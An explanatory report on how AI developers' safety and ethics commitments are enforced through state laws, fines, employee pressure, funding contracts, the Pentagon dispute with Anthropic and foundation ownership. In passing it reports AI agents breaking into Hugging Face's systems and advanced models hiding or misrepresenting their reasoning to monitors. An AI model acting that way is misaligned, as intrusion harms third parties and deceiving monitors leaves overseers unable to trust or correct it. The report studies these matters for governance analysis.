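The details for New York come from the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The state's regulator will also require each large developer to file a statement naming its current and recent owners, and to renew it every two years or whenever its owners change. xAI changed its legal status quietly, and a large developer that changed owners the same way would break this rule.

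Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of each large developer. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this is the first such requirement in any American state. The audits should help detect violations, since an auditor can look at test results that a company would not publish.

#### What California can and can't stop

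SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards.

In the case of the rival's dangerous model, California can fine the company if it releases the model when its own framework forbids it. But the company can rewrite the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public could learn of the change after the model is already on sale. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about following the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

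Many ethical promises fall outside the law. SB 53 deals with the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Google could therefore have deleted its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools just as easily if SB 53 had been in force.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if the model was undermining its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI might well have had no duty to report the break-in. According to the California State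 Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

#### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they tell the authorities or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights, but is critical of it overall.

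The protection leaves out contractors, whom the legislature dropped from the bill, and most employees outside safety work. But an older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its framework, so the older law should also protect a salesperson who reports such a breach to the state. Nobody could have used the older law this way when frameworks were voluntary.

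#### What a fine costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute. California's largest fine for a single violation equals just under eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes.

The European maximum is in a different range. Three per cent of a year's revenue is eleven days of sales, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. (The actual limit depends on the previous year's revenue, which was much lower.)

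A California fine alone wouldn't deter a developer that expected to earn $100 million from an early release. But directors who chose to pay the fine for that reason would breach their duties, and a finding by the state would help shareholders sue them. Breaking the framework could also involve several violations, though SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. These risks probably worry a board more than the fine. A board can avoid most of them by rewriting the framework before the release.

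Besides issuing fines, the European Commission can act through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a duty they can't escape by rewriting their own frameworks. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to letting an outsider stop the release of a dangerous model, at least in Europe. But the law leaves a lot to the Commission's judgement, and most of the companies the Commission would act against are American, so a withdrawal could easily become a trade dispute.

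#### Enforcement so far

These powers are almost unused. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was unclear and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act by themselves over long periods, which this one couldn't. California does not appear to have announced any fines under SB 53, and by December 2026 the European Commission had had the power to fine for only four months. The dispute shows that when companies write their own rules, ambiguous wording can protect them from enforcement.

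Developers and the federal government can also challenge the laws themselves. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A judge refused to suspend that law during the case, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins on appeal, developers may try similar arguments against the duty to publish a framework.

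### Laws that the companies help to write

Statutes have two advantages for enforcing AI ethics, though they may not be the only way to do it. They apply whether or not a company's founders agree, and they bind its rivals as well. Binding rivals answers the argument that Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause, because a company loses much less by holding back a dangerous model if its competitors must do the same.

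The conclusion is a little too strong, since charity law preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI without any AI statute. It also assumes that legislators will write demanding laws, and the companies have a lot of influence over those laws. California's legislature cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it into line with California's law, and the ban was removed. Industry lobbying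 probably doesn't fully explain these changes, because legislators also had to avoid a veto like the one that killed SB 1047.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential text, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would require no licence for outside evaluators, override some state laws, and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

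The standard for blocking a model may matter more than the wording on state laws. In the case of the two dangerous models, the government would have to prove that disaster was imminent using the developer's own test results. The developer would respond that a rival's equally dangerous model had been on sale for weeks without causing a disaster. Without proof of imminent disaster, a judge could have to allow the release even after finding the new model reckless.

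Dario Amodei's own proposals, published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sound much tougher. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Evaluators inside the companies would greatly improve detection, the weakest part of every American law so far.

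David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford. The plan might well have that effect. A compulsory wait also helps whichever company is ahead, because rivals can't catch up as easily by taking risks. But the state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could spare small companies in the same way. The safety advocates' complaint about the October bill seems more serious, because a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would leave the public less protected than it is now.

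Legislators need the companies' help because few people elsewhere know how developers test these models. It would be safer to take technical advice from the companies and let somebody else decide the penalties, the standard of proof and who can bring a case. Anthropic's rewritten bill will be a better guide to its intentions than Amodei's essay. If the bill still requires the government to prove an imminent catastrophe, the power he proposed in November to block risky training will be of very little use.

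## See whether commitments hold under pressure

American AI laws are new and almost unused, so the best evidence of whether a developer will keep a promise is how companies have acted under pressure to break one. Employees have often pushed companies to keep their promises, while investors and suppliers have reasons to want faster growth. In 2026, the US government punished a company that refused to give up a promise.

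### Staff protests at Google

About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned. That June the company said it would let the contract expire, and a week later it published its AI Principles, which included a ban on weapons. The protesters had strong leverage because AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Giving in was also fairly cheap. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, though some at Google hoped, according to internal emails, for $250 million a year.

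The employees who had won the pledge could not protect it. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers, left in 2019 after accusing Google of retaliating against her for her activism, which Google denied. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. Ten months later Google deleted the weapons pledge, and no protest as large as the one in 2018 followed. Still, the pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than Anthropic's promise to pause.

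Staff pressure can also remove a source of outside oversight. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on applying the principles. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it met. The loss for enforcement was small because the council could only have given advice. But Google didn't set up a similar body with different members.

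Google prevailed in the next big dispute. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment at once. Google called this a resignation, but she says she was fired. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, but she didn't return, and two months later Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Google may have given way in 2018 but not in 2020 because Maven was one small contract, while language models were becoming central to its business.

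### Ethics teams

Other companies have closed or broken up the teams they had hired to raise objections. In March 2023, while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30 members. Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the staff to generative AI. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems, but dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

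Closing an ethics team shows that management can remove its ethics specialists whenever it likes, but it doesn't prove that the company has stopped caring about ethics. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI that sets its internal rules, and ethics specialists may achieve more inside product teams than outside them.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied what such employees can do while they still have their jobs. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and conferences. Most interviewees said their colleagues were friendly and willing to help. But few had any authority to require changes, and they described three obstacles:

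- Product managers controlled time and money, so advice that would delay a launch often lost.
- Companies rewarded measurable results such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics is hard to measure. An intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature unrestricted than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone find such proof.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which ethics workers relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

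So anyone who objected bore the risk personally. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, with nobody to protect him. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru as a warning.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to describe them, but satisfied employees may also have seen less reason to take part. The interviews covered large technology and consulting firms in general, so the findings may not apply to a frontier developer where many people joined out of concern for AI safety.

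*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews in 2023 with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies, found that they made progress by presenting their concerns as matters of regulation or product quality. One interviewee in the earlier study likewise avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach works only for problems that are also legal risks or product defects. The finding also suggests that a law such as SB 53 could give safety staff more influence well before any company is fined, because employees wouldn't need to be persuasive if they could tell a product manager that a launch would be illegal.

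### Employees who fear their own models

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Unlike the Maven protesters, who had asked their employer to give up a contract, they wanted a government to act on the whole industry.

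Their employers came to support the general idea. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. But a company gives up little by supporting rules for everyone until those rules exist. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, outside evaluators are the only part of Amodei's proposals that the company will adopt on its own.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

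OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If so, a developer did accept a delay for safety, but it did so voluntarily, and outsiders can't tell how much the delay hurt it.

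The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree with them. But they are among the few people who have seen these models, and without them the public would know very little about the disagreement. They also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to monitors. Even employees who have full access and are willing to report dangers may therefore miss them.

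Anthropic's response also points to a gap in many safety promises. A developer can honor a promise not to release a dangerous model while using it internally, and the model can still do harm. Some of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were unreleased. A model that speeds up research is also valuable to its developer without any customers, so a company banned from releasing it would still have a strong reason to use it.

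Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023 to bring Altman back. There is no known case of most of a developer's staff making the same threat to stop a model. Such a threat would be harder to organise, since employees would have to agree on a technical judgement and risk their own shares, and they might have nowhere to go if every rival was building something similar.

### Money that depends on growth

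Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a developer without mentioning ethics, or even wanting it to break a promise, because its contracts with them can make waiting more expensive. The cost of delaying a model is roughly:

cost of delay = months of delay × (monthly revenue lost − monthly spending avoided)

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month and need $600 million a month of computing power. If the developer pays only for what it uses, a six-month delay costs 6 × ($1 billion − $600 million), or $2.4 billion. If it has already committed to pay for the computing power, it avoids no spending and the same delay costs $6 billion. (It could reduce the loss by using the idle machines for research or renting them out.)

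Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term obligations, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, as Zinner reports from the prospectus. That is $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion a month, based on the total Mowshowitz gives, so unless sales grow, these payments alone will exceed its revenue.

Anthropic can still afford to wait for a while. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, enough to cover payments at the first year's rate for almost 20 months, and it would keep selling its existing models during a delay. A pause lasting years would be harder to afford. At its third-quarter pace, the company would need more than 13 years of revenue to pay $900 billion. It has planned for very rapid growth, and each new commitment makes a long pause harder to choose.

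Some of Anthropic's funding also depends directly on its growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) cites company filings showing that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contracts. If Anthropic missed a target because it had held back a model, it could lose Google's money as well as the sales. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the November listing. That purchase counted towards Google's commitments and left another $10 billion, which Anthropic can request only if it meets certain conditions.

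Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, in its case for computing capacity. The October filing caps Amazon's stake at 12%, but the final prospectus lists its stake as 14.6% of the stock, so the cap may cover only some of its shares or measure the stake differently. The cap does little to limit Amazon's influence, because its shares carry almost no votes and its power comes from supplying the computers and money that Anthropic needs.

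Broadcom, a chip company, is Anthropic's supplier, lender and shareholder. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for Anthropic's quarterly rent on equipment. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. This arrangement helps with a short delay because Anthropic needs less cash now, but it makes a long delay worse because the debt keeps growing while the model earns nothing.

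Zinner rightly notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. A supplier expecting many billions of dollars from Anthropic has little reason to ruin it over a six-month delay, and a disaster caused by Claude would hurt the supplier too. But outsiders would probably never learn of a private threat, and the suppliers may not need to make one, since Anthropic's own finance staff can work out what a delay would cost.

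### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In early 2026 Anthropic kept a promise despite pressure from the US Defense Department, a customer with much more power than any of its suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

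The main record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws were written without anticipating how much AI could reveal about Americans.

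On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree and said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created mainly to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

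Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The last part was the most dangerous. The Pentagon contract was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue at the pace it later reached in the third quarter. But Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost the means to run its models. The formal notice that followed in March covered only the military's national security systems, but Anthropic still told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions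 or even billions of dollars.

Hegseth had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and most people would not want a software company to approve each military operation. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, also worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president.

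Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also had no way to switch off Claude or see what the military asked it, so the two limits were only contract terms. The company could not have detected or prevented a breach by itself.

#### Two courts, two answers

The government had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the source for the second ruling.

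| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Whether bad motives are necessary | Yes | No |
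| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost all its claims | Anthropic lost by two votes to one |

The California judge wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to make a public example of a critic. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the formal decision to label Anthropic a risk, saying "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, for sensitive work.

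The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that these didn't matter under the 2018 law. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking the label.

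Her warning matters for anyone relying on a similar promise. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but under the Washington ruling, the government can also treat the supplier's refusal as a security risk and tell its contractors not to use the supplier's products in government systems. Other developers now have a reason not to make such promises.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive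 in three major cases since 2018. The label still stands under the 2018 law. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

#### Why Anthropic kept this promise

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the promise to pause. The company justified the change on the grounds that its restraint would achieve little if rivals carried on. Anthropic still refused the ultimatum, although the same argument applied because the Pentagon had other suppliers ready.

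The most likely explanation is that one promise was much harder to keep than the other. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up some customers but could keep developing its best models. If it had paused, it would have lost its place among the leading developers. The limits on military use were also much clearer than the threshold for a pause. Anthropic could argue for months over whether a model had become dangerous enough, but it could hardly have accepted "all lawful uses" and told the public that nothing had changed. Amodei had also defended the limits publicly, so giving in would have embarrassed him.

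The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept real losses for some of their principles. It isn't evidence of enforcement, because no outsider could have made them refuse, and the most powerful outsider was trying to make them break the promise.

The losses also turned out to be bearable. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and the company went public that November. Its leaders could not have known this in February. A smaller developer, or one that relied mainly on government contracts, might not have survived the same treatment.

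### What rival developers agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. The published terms allowed the models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. Critics pointed out that the department writes that policy, but OpenAI replied that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at the time. Within days, OpenAI added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

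In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", which may be partly unfair. OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud systems with its own safety controls, and involve engineers with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had, even though its written limits are weaker. Few outsiders will be able to check whether it does work, because the work is classified.

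Other developers also accepted the department's terms. In February xAI agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly included wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of Google employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but their protest did not stop the deal. A much larger protest in 2018 had ended the company's Maven contract.

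In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees took their objections to court instead, filing a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, their employers' competitor (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The brief couldn't change the agreements their own companies had signed.

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses the company thought wrong, but the military could still get advanced AI from suppliers with looser terms. If Congress banned those uses, the ban would apply whichever company won the contract, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include them.

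## Compare foundation, nonprofit and cooperative ownership

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it keep either its promise to pause or its limits on military use. But a developer could have a different kind of private owner. Foundations, nonprofits and cooperatives have run breweries, hospitals and banks for more than a century, and economists have compared many of them with ordinary companies. Most of these studies measure profit, survival or quality of care, so they are only indirect evidence about ethical promises.

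### Why most companies belong to investors

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines owners as people who have the right both to control a firm and to receive its net earnings. They nearly always come from the firm's "patrons", his word for anyone who lends it money, works for it, supplies it or buys from it. On this view, an ordinary company is a cooperative whose members supply capital.

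A firm has less reason to exploit its owners than to exploit people who only have contracts with it. In the early nineteenth century, an American life insurer owned by investors could have collected premiums for decades, gambled with the money and left nothing for the policyholders' families. Buyers knew this, so only insurers owned by their policyholders could sell policies covering a whole life.

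Ownership has costs too, because owners must bear risk, supervise managers and agree with one another. Hansmann expects the owners to be whichever group makes the total cost lowest:

total cost if group j owns the firm = Oⱼ + C₁ⱼ + C₂ⱼ + … + Cₙⱼ

Here Oⱼ is the cost of ownership by group j, and each C is the cost of contracting with one of the n groups of patrons while group j owns the firm.

Suppose investor ownership of an AI developer costs $2 billion a year, wary employees add $3 billion, and wary customers add $4 billion, for a total of $9 billion. If employees owned the developer, ownership might cost $3 billion and customers might still add $4 billion, but lenders afraid of losing their money might add $9 billion. The total would be $16 billion, so investor ownership would be cheaper.

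The sum leaves out anyone who has no dealings with the firm, which may include a person whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack. If investor ownership also led to releases that cost bystanders $10 billion a year, the answer wouldn't change, although society would be worse off. *The Foundations of Multistakeholding* (Borzaga and Sacchetti, 2014) adds the costs of shutting some groups out of decisions, but it too focuses on a firm's patrons.

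Hansmann observes that policyholders who owned their insurers had very little control over them but were still protected, because no other owner stood to gain from cheating them. Removing the person who profits from a breach may therefore matter more than giving someone else the power to stop it. He also observes that investor-owned insurers became trustworthy enough to compete once states regulated their reserves, so regulation can provide some of the protection that a different owner would.

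### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that controls a business. A founder usually gives it the shares, and it has no owners. The Hedgehog Review's *There Are Alternatives* reports that foundation-controlled companies account for more than 70% of the value of the Danish stock market.

The details vary a good deal:

- The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes at the drug company Novo Nordisk, according to Variant's *AI Governance*, with only about 28% of the stock.
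- The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer. A learned society, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, elects its board from among its own members, so the board doesn't choose its successors.
- At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the stock but no votes. A separate trust company holds about 93% of the votes and almost no stock.
- The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the optics company Zeiss, and its statute forbids it to sell the shares.

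#### Survival and returns

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, against 10% of the rest. The foundation-owned companies also financed more of their assets with equity rather than debt, by 11 percentage points after allowing for size, industry and profits.

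Part of the gap in survival comes from when foundations are set up. A founder typically sets one up some 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had not survived, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is more convincing but still overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, since a company that a foundation acquired at 45 had already survived to that age.

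Compared with family companies, though, foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to close or be taken over, and they scored about the same on investment. Much of the apparent effect of foundation ownership may come from having any patient owner with a large stake.

Critics expect managers with no real owner above them to become complacent. The Danish data give this limited support. Managers generally left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses.

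*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) looked beyond Denmark at 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020, matching foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, but only 97 of them had enough data to include. Successful founders may also be the most likely to set up a foundation, which could explain some of the difference. Schröder and Thomsen respond that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, longer than any founder could foresee. But a company that collapsed in those years would not be in the sample. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is superior. Several foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped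 fund the research.

Schröder and Thomsen found that, among foundation-owned companies, the listed ones earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar unlisted ones and invested much less. They suspect that pressure from outside shareholders is the cause. If they are right, a stock market listing can weaken a foundation's influence even when it keeps voting control, which should interest Anthropic and OpenAI.

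#### Ethics under pressure

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which rate matters such as emissions, working conditions and human rights, are the closest thing to a test of whether foundation-owned companies keep their promises. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others. They also kept up their scores during the 2008 financial crisis while other companies cut back, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*. This is encouraging because such spending is easiest to drop in a crisis.

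The result depends somewhat on the method. An earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability: International Evidence*, found that foundation-owned companies scored higher than family companies, but only that they did no worse than investor-owned ones. ESG scores also rely heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. Foundation ownership does not guarantee good conduct either. Bosch supplied engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 it accepted a €90 million fine in Germany for failing to supervise its staff properly.

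Foundations can remove directors. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation fell out with the company's board, which it thought had been slow to respond to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. OpenAI's nonprofit had tried something comparable in 2023 and failed within days. But at Novo Nordisk, no rival had offered to hire the whole staff, and the foundation wanted better business results, as did other shareholders.

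This difference helps explain a count by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. Gioino reports that they found only three companies that have ever had mission guardians able to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count leaves out Novo Nordisk, even though its foundation can outvote everybody else. That foundation depends on the company's dividends, so it seldom has a reason to override investors for the sake of a mission. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, describes this as one of two main models of nonprofit control, in which the business exists to fund the charity.

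Most of the good financial record therefore comes from foundations whose missions need the profits, so it is weak evidence about a foundation that has to give up billions to keep a dangerous model off the market. Copenhagen Business School notes that Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's new structure increasingly resembles the European foundations. This helps enforcement because the OpenAI Foundation has become a more familiar kind of owner, but hurts it because the foundation now has more to lose from a delay.

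The Foundation also shares most of its directors with the company, which is a weakness by European standards. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept its distance from the company's managers. A more distant board must ask for information, as an outside owner would, and can judge it objectively.

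#### Steward ownership

Some founders use a looser arrangement called steward ownership, in which the people who control a company can't sell that control for their own profit. Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a version of it in 2022, so the people who control the company don't get richer by breaking its promises. A trust holds all the voting stock, which is 2% of the total, and a nonprofit that funds environmental work holds the other 98%, as Variant describes.

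Anthropic uses part of this design. The shares that give its trust and its founders their power carry no claim on profits. But the founders also own ordinary stock worth many billions of dollars, and they would have to give all of it away to match Patagonia.

Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* calls the arrangement a niche phenomenon and notes that no European Union country has a legal form designed for it. Sanders, Thomsen and Ørberg (2026) have drafted a European model law for enterprise foundations, which would make those foundations easier to set up. In the United States, tax law is the larger obstacle. Private foundations generally face heavy penalties for owning more than 20% of a business. Since 2018, a foundation that owns all of a business and gives away all the profits can qualify for an exception. Jones explains in *Enterprise Foundations* that OpenAI's nonprofit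 avoids the rule because it is a public charity.

### Nonprofits and hidden quality

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control it. Hansmann thinks this restriction is useful when customers can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays for a parent's nursing home, for example, may not find out that the staff use sedatives to keep residents quiet and save on nurses. If the people who control the home can't pocket the savings, they have less reason to allow this.

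AI safety has the same feature. A customer can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer properly tested its ability to help people make biological weapons. So it matters whether nonprofit owners really cut fewer corners where customers can't see.

#### Nursing homes and hospitals

The most careful evidence on nursing homes concerns private equity firms, which buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied American homes, including 1,674 that such firms had bought. The homes attract different patients, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. Because patients tend to choose a home nearby, the researchers instead used how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to another. This difference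 in distance affects where patients go but shouldn't otherwise affect their health.

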